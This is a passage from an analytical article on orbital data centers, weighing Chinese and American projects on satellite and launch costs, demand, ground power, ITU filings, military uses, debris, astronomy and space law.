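Comparing construction costs favors orbit in one respect, because buildings and grid connections last much longer than satellites. If the ground facilities last 20 years and satellites last five, then on van Berkel's figures, five years' use of the facilities and their electricity would cost about $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, satellites could match that only if launch and construction together cost no more than $240 to $330 per kilogram. Counting interest at 8 percent raises that limit to between $330 and $480, because the owner of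 a building pays for it long before using all of it. A launch price of $200 per kilogram would then leave $130 to $280 for building each kilogram of satellite.

### The satellites may be a bigger problem than the rockets

At the roundtable Zhang covered, Xue Xiaobu of the satellite maker Qingdao Shanghe Feisuo said a traditional communications satellite of about one ton costs 200 million to 300 million yuan to build. That is roughly $30,000 to $44,000 per kilogram. At such prices, an orbital data center would be far too expensive even if launch were free.

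Xue said the industry wants to cut the price of a satellite to tens of millions of yuan soon and to single-digit millions later. He wants manufacturers to standardize the main parts and copy the methods of the electric car industry, where China has already cut costs sharply. At 10 million yuan, a one-ton satellite would cost about $1,500 per kilogram, still above Turyshev's range. At 5 million yuan, it would cost about $740 per kilogram.

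However, the price of a whole satellite is a poor guide, because a small satellite can be cheap and still cost a lot per kilowatt. ADA Space's satellites on order cost about 33 million yuan each, which already meets the near-term target. Even if each carried a 10-kilowatt computer like Libra's, they would cost about $490,000 per kilowatt before launch. By van Berkel's figures, a complete data center on the ground costs $35,000 to $60,000 per kilowatt, including chips. Under the most generous version of Turyshev's condition, a 10-kilowatt satellite could cost at most about 2.7 million yuan, including launch but not chips.

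Small production runs explain part of that gap. ADA Space has orders for only 37 satellites, whereas SpaceX has more than 10,000 in orbit. SpaceX's early Starlink satellites reportedly cost less than $1 million each, or under about $3,300 per kilogram, a tenth of the traditional price. So mass production lowers the cost of satellites, but not yet by enough for an orbital data center.

Computing satellites may benefit less from mass production than communications satellites have, because manufacturers have little experience making large folding radiators in volume. But cooling is close to 30 percent of the cost, so even free radiators would reduce the total by less than a third, and the other parts have to become much cheaper as well.

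### Musk's forecast

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three at the latest", according to Goldman. That would be by January 2028 or January 2029.

He reasons, in a passage van Berkel quotes, that launching a million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually with no continuing operating or maintenance costs. The multiplication is right, but launching a million tonnes a year would take about 5,000 Starship flights at 200 tonnes each, or almost 14 a day. The forecast also omits the cost of steering the satellites, communicating with them and replacing those that fail.

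SpaceX is more careful when it addresses investors. In a filing with the US securities regulator in May 2026, the company wrote that its timeline for 100 gigawatts a year depends on unproven innovations and "may be difficult or impossible to determine". As van Berkel points out, the doubt here is about when SpaceX could reach the goal, not whether it is feasible, but that doubt still bears on a forecast of two to three years.

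Several experts told Goldman that the timing was wrong:

- Kathleen Curlee, who studies the American space economy at Georgetown University, doubted that even 2030 or 2035 was possible.
- Josep Miquel Jornet, an engineer at Northeastern University, expected perhaps three to five satellites that together resemble a tiny data center.
- Jeff Thornburg, who led the development of Starship's Raptor engine, expected a working system in three to five years at the earliest and mass production only after 2030.
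- Boon Ooi of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute said a gigawatt would need about one square kilometer of solar panels, which would be very heavy and expensive to launch.

Ooi's estimate is too low, since even panels without any losses would cover about 2.5 square kilometers. Correcting it strengthens his argument.

In the February 2026 interviews, Thornburg said Starship was still several years from flying routinely. It has since reached orbit, and both of its stages have returned successfully. Thornburg also warned people not to bet against Musk and thought engineers would eventually make orbital data centers work. The forecast remains unlikely to come true by January 2029, because it also requires satellites that produce several times more power per kilogram than today's and a factory to mass-produce them. Even if SpaceX succeeded, that would be weak evidence about a Chinese operator's costs,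 because SpaceX has Starship.

### Who would pay

At the roundtable, Li Ye of the Shanghai Industrial Technology Innovation Promotion Association said the biggest question is who will pay for computing in space and how to charge them. AI companies on the ground often charge by the token, but Li doubted that this would suit orbit, where some jobs come in short bursts, some run intermittently and others last a long time. The industry has no common pricing standard yet.

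If operators charged by the token, customers could easily compare prices in orbit with prices on the ground. This would be risky for operators, because they would have to match the price of the cheapest suitable data center on Earth, which keeps falling as chips improve.

Orbital data centers would also need steady demand. A satellite costs almost the same whether it is busy or idle, so one that works 40 percent of the time costs about twice as much per job as one that works 80 percent of the time. Turyshev considers only a narrow set of jobs sent from the ground suitable, such as rendering films or running large numbers of simulations, which need a lot of computing but little communication and can wait. But customers who can wait can also compare prices for spare capacity on the ground.

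Starlink's success may reduce the need for computers in orbit, even though it is the obvious counterexample to doubts about demand for them. Many people once doubted that satellite internet could make money, but Zhang reports that Starlink has nearly 9 million users and had revenue of about $11.4 billion in 2025. However, Starlink sells connections to people who often have no good alternative, and once connected, they can use any data center on Earth.

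In-orbit processing has better prospects because customers judge it differently. Turyshev argues that it should be judged by how much each added kilogram and watt improves the satellite's mission, rather than by what a data center on the ground would cost. For example, a government might pay for faster landslide warnings even at today's launch prices. The rocket maker i-Space wants to enter this market, especially in places without ground communications. But such work needs far less than a gigawatt of power.

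The Chinese industry recognizes the problem. At the forum that the China Securities Journal covered, Gao Hui, deputy chief designer at the satellite maker GalaxySpace, said that commercial space companies have to find a business that sustains itself. Gao added that the industry is only at the "space computer" stage of a very long process. Li hopes for customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, but said operators would first have to settle how different countries' rules apply to data processed in orbit.

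Li also suggested extending China's "computing vouchers", which subsidize the use of data centers on the ground, to the early years of computing in space. Vouchers could give operators their first customers and help them learn which services people want. They would not make the satellites cheaper, so the government would have to keep paying until costs fell or decide that it wanted computing in orbit for other reasons.

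## Why China wants computing in orbit, and the objections

A government could choose to pay for computing in orbit even if it always cost more than computing on the ground. Chinese researchers, companies and newspapers say that satellites gather more data than they can send down, that AI needs more power and land than is easily available on Earth, and that orbits and radio frequencies are filling up. Foreign analysts also cite military use and rivalry with the United States.

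### More data than satellites can send down

Zhejiang Lab's case for Three-Body starts with the limited bandwidth between satellites and the ground. Li Chao estimates that users get less than 10 percent of the data from most satellites, which is plausible for a satellite with an ordinary radio. At 300 megabits per second, a six-minute pass over a ground station delivers 13.5 gigabytes, and five passes a day deliver about 68 gigabytes. One of Europe's Sentinel-2 imaging satellites gathers roughly 800 gigabytes a day, so five such passes would bring down about 8 percent of it.

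Li expects the gap to widen. He forecasts that 3,000 satellites will produce 300 petabytes a day in 2032, or 100 terabytes each, almost 1,500 times what those five passes can carry. The forecast is probably too high, since the average satellite would have to gather more than a hundred times as much data as a Sentinel-2. But even a small fraction of that volume would exceed what the passes can carry.

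The landslide warning that Xie Hongjun of i-Space described illustrates the effect of the delay. Suppose a Chinese radar satellite records 20 gigabytes of echoes from an unstable slope in the Andes and needs three hours to reach a ground station it can use. Sending the data takes nine minutes, longer than one pass, so the rest arrives on the next orbit, about 95 minutes later. Computers on the ground then turn the echoes into an image and compare it with an earlier one to see whether the slope has moved. The warning goes out roughly five hours after the satellite flew over.

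A satellite that did this work itself might need half an hour. It could then send the location and speed of the movement, a few kilobytes of data, through a relay satellite. This would save much less time for a slope in Sichuan, where a Chinese ground station is in range almost at once. Radar satellites often return to exactly the same track only every week or two, so neither method would warn of a slope that gives way between visits.

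The best objection is that operators can improve the link to the ground instead of computing in orbit. The European Space Agency gets Sentinel-2's data down with faster radios, stations near the Arctic and relay satellites that collect data by laser. China is catching up. In 2024 a Chinese satellite sent data to the ground by laser at 100 gigabits per second, according to *Orbital geopolitics*, a study of Chinese satellite internet by the German research institute MERICS. At that speed, one six-minute pass under a cloudless sky would deliver 4.5 terabytes, over 300 times as much as the radio.

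However, China has less access to foreign ground stations than Europe or the United States. MERICS reports that Chinese experts see the country's lack of control over ground networks abroad as a reason to build a communications backbone in space. Limited ground access also makes it more useful for a satellite to finish processing its data before it passes back over China.

Sending only results also risks losing the raw data. Researchers need the original images if they later want to look for something else in them or check a warning with a better model. The case for in-orbit processing is therefore strongest for urgent warnings and for discarding pictures of clouds, and weaker for long-term scientific records.

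### Power and land on the ground

In a December 2025 document, CASC proposed moving energy-intensive AI work into orbit. In June 2026, *China launches space computing hub as SpaceX gears up for historic IPO* (Jiang, 2026) described Beijing's new innovation center as part of an attempt to bypass energy bottlenecks. The argument is best known from Elon Musk, who told an audience in March that "you're power constrained on Earth", whereas in space "it's always sunny" (Michigan Public, *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space*, 2026).

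Musk's argument fits the United States much better than China. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 2.4 times as much as the US (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). A data center that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, less than 0.1% of China's total.

Supply is also growing fast. Yew and Wen report that China wants to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, or a gigawatt every 29 hours. Renewable sources, which rarely run at full capacity, are to provide two thirds of the growth. Even if the new plants averaged a fifth of their capacity, China would add a gigawatt of continuous power about every six days.

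Growth in AI would not soon change this. The International Energy Agency expects data centers worldwide to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克预言AI算力将全部搬上太空* (2026). That is about 9 percent of the electricity China generated in 2025.

American companies face longer waits for power. Yew and Wen cite the agency's estimate that a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years to build, and a Singapore professor's remark that the US doesn't make enough transformers for its own grid. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" with China. In an interview reported by Vesti's *Маск предложил перенести ИИ в космос для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026), Musk says that putting AI in space is the only way to compete with China. If he is right that America needs orbit to get around its power shortage, that reason doesn't apply to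 China.

Experts have made a similar objection. Ling links to another South China Morning Post article, whose headline reports experts' view that China "can't buy" Musk's theory about AI centers in space. Jinko Solar, a Chinese panel maker that could profit from the idea, has also played it down. When investors bid up solar shares in February 2026, the company warned them that solar power in space had "no clear solution, commercial projects or revenue", according to The Star's *Space-computing push of Elon Musk's SpaceX shines beam on China's solar supply* (2026). The same article gives a forecast that China will add up to 240 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2026, presumably nearly all of it on the ground.

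China's power is not always where its data centers are. Beijing and Shanghai, whose city governments back several of the orbital projects, have little land to spare. But companies can build data centers elsewhere and connect them by cable. Envision, a Chinese energy company, has opened the first 120 megawatts of an AI campus in Inner Mongolia, and large Chinese technology companies have already taken all of that capacity, according to InternetUA's *SpaceX хоче перенести центри ШІ в космос* (2026). That is enough power for 12,000 computers like the one on Libra. Envision wants to expand the campus to over 2 gigawatts and get about 80 percent of its electricity directly from nearby wind farms. It also wants to have up to 5 gigawatts of AI capacity in deserts by 2030.

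The company set those targets itself and may miss them, but it has already built on the ground about an eighth of what CASC wants in orbit. The campus is in Chifeng, about 340 km from Beijing, which is less than half the altitude of Orbital Chenguang's planned orbit.

Land is no more of a constraint than power. Enough solar panels to supply a gigawatt around the clock, with storage for the night, would cover very roughly 100 to 150 square kilometers, about one ten-thousandth of Inner Mongolia. China's scarcest input for AI is advanced chips, and putting data centers in orbit worsens the shortage because operators have to launch spare chips.

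The power argument could become relevant to China later, for example if AI came to need hundreds of gigawatts and local residents resisted new power plants. That possibility would be a reason to keep studying orbital data centers, but hardly a reason to build a gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

### Frequencies and orbits

Satellites share the radio spectrum, so governments register their satellite networks with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to help prevent interference. A country that files later has to coordinate with those that filed earlier and avoid disrupting their networks' signals.

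In late December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites. *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) reports that 193,428 of them belong to two networks, CTC-1 and CTC-2. A new body, the Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation, is responsible for both. ISS Tracker's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites* reports that each network would have 96,714 satellites in 3,660 orbital planes, and that CTC-1 has already reached the stage at which China asks other countries to coordinate. By June 2026, Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) put the total at 244,000.

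China Daily describes the December filings as part of a race among major powers for scarce orbits and frequencies, but adds that filing alone doesn't secure them (Cheng and Ma (2026), in *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion*). The ITU sets deadlines to discourage "paper satellites", which operators register without a real prospect of launching. An operator has seven years from the filing to start using the frequencies. After that, it has two years to launch 10 percent of the constellation, five to launch half and seven to launch all of it.

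| Deadline for CTC-1 and CTC-2 | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| End of 2032 | First use of the frequencies |
| End of 2034 | About 19,300 |
| End of 2037 | About 96,700 |
| End of 2039 | 193,428 |

If an operator misses a deadline, the ITU reduces the size of the constellation it recognizes. The first large target, for 2034, is at least ten times the number of Chinese-made satellites now in orbit, which Advanced Television puts at 1,300 to 1,900.

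China's two big broadband constellations show how hard such deadlines are to meet. To keep their full rights, Guowang and Qianfan must each have 10 percent of their planned satellites in orbit by the end of 2026, or about 2,800 in total. A year before the deadline, MERICS counted only about 260 in orbit and called the target impossible.

Most observers doubt that China will launch the CTC networks at full size. Grey calls the filing a strategic move rather than a near-term plan, and China in Space's *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful* describes a launch on that scale as very unlikely. A large filing is still useful because it keeps options open at little cost and later applicants have to plan around it.

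However, an operator can meet the ITU's deadlines with ordinary communications satellites, which are lighter and cheaper than computing satellites. The ITU also doesn't regulate laser links, so a computing constellation could do much of its work without registered frequencies, though it would still need radio to control the satellites.

A better argument is that the most useful orbits have limited room. In low orbit, the ITU registers frequencies together with a description of the orbits, but it doesn't reserve a place for each satellite. Whoever fills a good orbit first makes it harder for others to use safely. Dawn-dusk orbits, the best for a data center, form a narrow band. If SpaceX or Google filled much of it, Chinese operators might have to accept less suitable altitudes or more time in shadow. That is a reasonable motive for starting early if orbital data centers turn out to be worth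 building.

### Military and emergency use

The evidence on military interest is mainly about communications satellites. MERICS reports that Starlink's extensive use in Ukraine surprised China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). PLA researchers have since studied how to disable an opponent's satellites. PLA analysts see Guowang, which is officially civilian, as a counter to American military activity in low orbit. MERICS adds that Guowang could give drones and mobile units faster connections.

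Extending this to computing satellites takes a further inference, since the uses that Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space publicize are civilian. But software that finds a fire in a picture of a forest works much like software that finds a ship in a picture of the sea. A satellite running such software on board could send the ship's position straight to a unit in the area, without relying on a ground station that an enemy could attack. An army would be interested in getting the position sooner, just as a forestry service wants faster fire warnings.

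China could also make many of the parts for such satellites itself. According to MERICS, the country is basically self-sufficient in radiation-hardened chips because American export controls pushed Chinese scientists, including those at CASC, to develop replacements. These chips still lag behind Western ones, but a military satellite that only has to recognize ships doesn't need the fastest processor.

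The military case is fairly strong for many satellites with modest computers, but much weaker for a gigawatt of computing. Finding ships takes a tiny fraction of that power, and square kilometers of solar panels on a predictable path would be easy to track and hit. The PLA's planners should be aware of the danger from its research on attacking satellites. Spreading the gigawatt over thousands of satellites would make it harder to destroy, though the ground stations would remain vulnerable.

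Emergencies are a more openly stated reason. Chinese experts cited by MERICS say the country has strong infrastructure at home but lacks it abroad for "emergency scenarios" and "handling complex international situations". Damage to undersea cables in the Baltic and around Taiwan has made such worries more concrete. A satellite network could keep a ship, an embassy or a disaster area connected after a cable breaks, although a communications satellite would usually be enough, as with ADA Space's robots.

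### Rivalry with the United States

Journalists give rivalry as a reason more often than Chinese organizations do. Reuters called the plan CASC announced in January a challenge to Musk's, and Jiang wrote that the technology race with the US was moving into space. Tom's Hardware cited the research firm SemiAnalysis, which noted that China approved the Beijing innovation center a week before Musk presented SpaceX's AI1 satellite.

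That timing is weak evidence that China is reacting to SpaceX. The Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications started its Tiansuan constellation in 2021, and the first Three-Body satellites flew in May 2025. The Beijing gigawatt plan became public in November 2025, two months before SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. American plans did not start the Chinese ones, but they may have made them more urgent and easier to finance.

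The programs look very different depending on whether one counts satellites or plans.

| Program | In orbit in early December 2026 | Planned or requested |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | No AI1 satellite | First Nvidia computer aimed at 2027; up to 1 million satellites |
| Starcloud | 1 satellite with an Nvidia H100 | Up to 88,000 satellites |
| Google Suncatcher | 1 satellite with four AI chips | Larger launch in early 2029 |
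| Blue Origin Project Sunrise | None reported | Up to 51,600 satellites |
| Three-Body and Star Compute | 20 satellites | About 1,000 and 2,800 satellites |
| Orbital Chenguang | 1 test satellite | 16 centers of about 1 GW each by 2035 |
| CASC | None identified as part of its plan | "Gigawatt-class" infrastructure, 2026–2030 |

Starcloud, an American startup backed by Nvidia, launched its satellite in November 2025 and trained a model on it the following month. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) calls this the first training of a large model in space, but nanoGPT, the model known to have been trained on an H100 in orbit, is tiny by current standards. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $2.3 billion.

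Google's first Suncatcher satellite, built with the imaging company Planet, launched on 1 October 2026 with four of Google's AI chips, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. It sent down its first answer from an AI model before the end of the month, Beals (2026) announced in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. The satellite produced the answer, a haiku, while passing over Svalbard, 凤凰网 reports. ADA Space had received answers from Qwen3 in orbit eleven months earlier.

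Google has also ordered a launch on Blue Origin's large New Glenn rocket for the first quarter of 2029. Each satellite on that flight should have about as much computing power as one data center rack, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026). Blue Origin's own Project Sunrise is only a request to launch. Blue Origin founder Jeff Bezos expects orbital data centers to take around 20 years to become cheaper than those on the ground, 凤凰网 reports.

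Chinese groups are therefore ahead in hardware that has flown. Starcloud's H100 and Google's four chips together reach about 9 POPS with 8-bit numbers, if Google used the Trillium model it tested for radiation. Libra alone, at 32 petaflops, is over three times as fast.

SpaceX could end that lead with a single launch. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) puts AI1's power at 150 kilowatts, and other reports range from 120 to 175. One satellite would therefore have at least 12 times the power of Libra's computer. In September 2026, Starship placed 26 Starlink V3 satellites in orbit, and 凤凰网 reports that the computing satellites will use the same platform. SpaceX also has far more money. Its stock market listing raised about $75 billion, according to Zhang, almost 800 times as much as ADA Space's, though much of SpaceX's money will go to other projects.

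The request for a million satellites deserves as much skepticism as China's for 200,000. At 120 kilowatts each, the million satellites would supply 120 gigawatts, and a company can ask for permission long before it can build anything on that scale. The three American requests in the table total about 1.14 million satellites, more than four times the Chinese total at the ITU.

Rivalry is a good reason for China to run tests. If SpaceX made computing in orbit cheap, a country with no experience of radiators, laser links or AI chips in space would be years behind, and a few test satellites would reduce that risk at little cost. But rivalry doesn't justify building a gigawatt of capacity before anyone knows whether it is profitable. China would be copying a solution to America's power shortage, and using rockets that its own broadband constellations need.

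### Do China and America want different things?

Ling's contrast between Chinese in-orbit processing and American computing for Earth fits most Chinese satellites now in orbit, but not the largest Chinese plans. CASC and Orbital Chenguang also want to serve users on Earth. Processing satellite images alone could not plausibly use Orbital Chenguang's 16 gigawatts, even under Li Chao's high forecast.

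American companies also process data in orbit. Planet, Google's partner, sells pictures of the Earth and has put small Nvidia computers on some of its imaging satellites. The Chinese and American plans differ mostly in their order. Chinese groups began with work that is useful at a small scale and hope to move on to general computing, while SpaceX wants to begin with general computing because it expects its launches to be cheap enough. A Chinese operator could stop after the first stage and still have a useful system, so SpaceX has more to lose if demand for computing in orbit never appears.

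### Crowded orbits

Any of these plans would make low orbit more dangerous for everyone else. SpaceX's roughly 10,000 Starlink satellites make at least 144,400 maneuvers every six months to avoid collisions, according to China in Space, or one every 12 or 13 days for each satellite. At that rate, the satellites in the two CTC networks would make about 15,000 maneuvers a day. The actual number could be much higher, because the number of possible close approaches grows roughly with the square of the number of satellites.

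Computing satellites are also large, which makes them more likely to be hit by debris. AI1 would be 20 meters tall and 70 meters across, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). A collision can create thousands of fragments, each able to damage another satellite. *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* criticizes developers for treating orbit as free of the physical limits they face on the ground, even though low orbit can safely hold only a limited number of objects.

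A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit can follow the line between day and night in either direction, northward on the morning side or northward on the evening side. If two operators chose opposite directions at the same height, their satellites would cross paths above the equator almost head-on, at about 15 km per second. Operators can avoid this by agreeing on directions and keeping to different heights, but China and the United States would have to share accurate positions for thousands of satellites. MERICS notes that the Chinese government has accused Starlink of raising the risk of collisions. China's own filings weaken that complaint and give it a stronger interest in common rules.

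### The night sky

Sunlit satellites leave bright streaks in telescope images, and the International Astronomical Union asks operators to keep them too faint to see with the naked eye. The geometry of dawn-dusk orbits reduces this problem in two ways, even though satellites in them are in sunlight almost all the time.

At most latitudes the satellites are above the horizon mainly in roughly the first two hours after sunset and the last two before sunrise, so the middle of the night would stay fairly clear. Their solar panels also face the Sun, so people on the dark side of the Earth would mostly see the unlit backs. Near the poles in winter, the satellites could be visible for much longer.

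Some astronomy would still suffer. Astronomers look for asteroids close to the Sun's direction at dusk and dawn, when these satellites are in view. Radiators at 57 °C emit most strongly at an infrared wavelength of about 9 micrometers, within a band that ground-based telescopes use. If Orbital Chenguang built one of its gigawatt centers as a single square of panels, it would be about 2.4 km on each side. Seen face-on from 700 to 800 km away, it would look about a third as wide as the full Moon.

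### Whose law applies in orbit

A computer in orbit is still subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which China and the United States have both joined, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments are responsible for what their private companies do in space. A satellite that ADA Space operates and China registers is therefore under Chinese law wherever it flies. The countries it passes over have no authority over it, because national airspace does not extend into orbit.

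The customer's own law applies as well. Suppose a hospital in Malaysia sends patients' scans to a Chinese satellite for analysis. The hospital must still follow Malaysian data protection rules, and the satellite's operator must follow Chinese rules, including any duty to give the authorities access to data. For the patients, this is much like sending the scans to a data center in China. Moving the computing to orbit does not solve this problem, which Li Ye expects operators to face in the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

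AI laws can also apply to computing in orbit. The European Union's AI Act covers some companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, so the act could apply to a model on a Chinese satellite when someone in Paris uses it. Countries can also refuse to license the ground stations and radio frequencies that a service needs on their territory.

Liability for accidents is harder to settle. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the country that launched a satellite pays for damage the satellite causes on the ground, regardless of fault. For a collision in orbit, the country pays only if it, or people for whom it is responsible, was at fault, and there are few binding traffic rules for judging fault.

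Enforcement would also be difficult when the dispute is about the computer itself. A court could fine a satellite's operator or order it to stop a service, but investigators could not seize the computer and examine what it ran, as they can with a server on the ground. They would have to rely on records the operator sent down.
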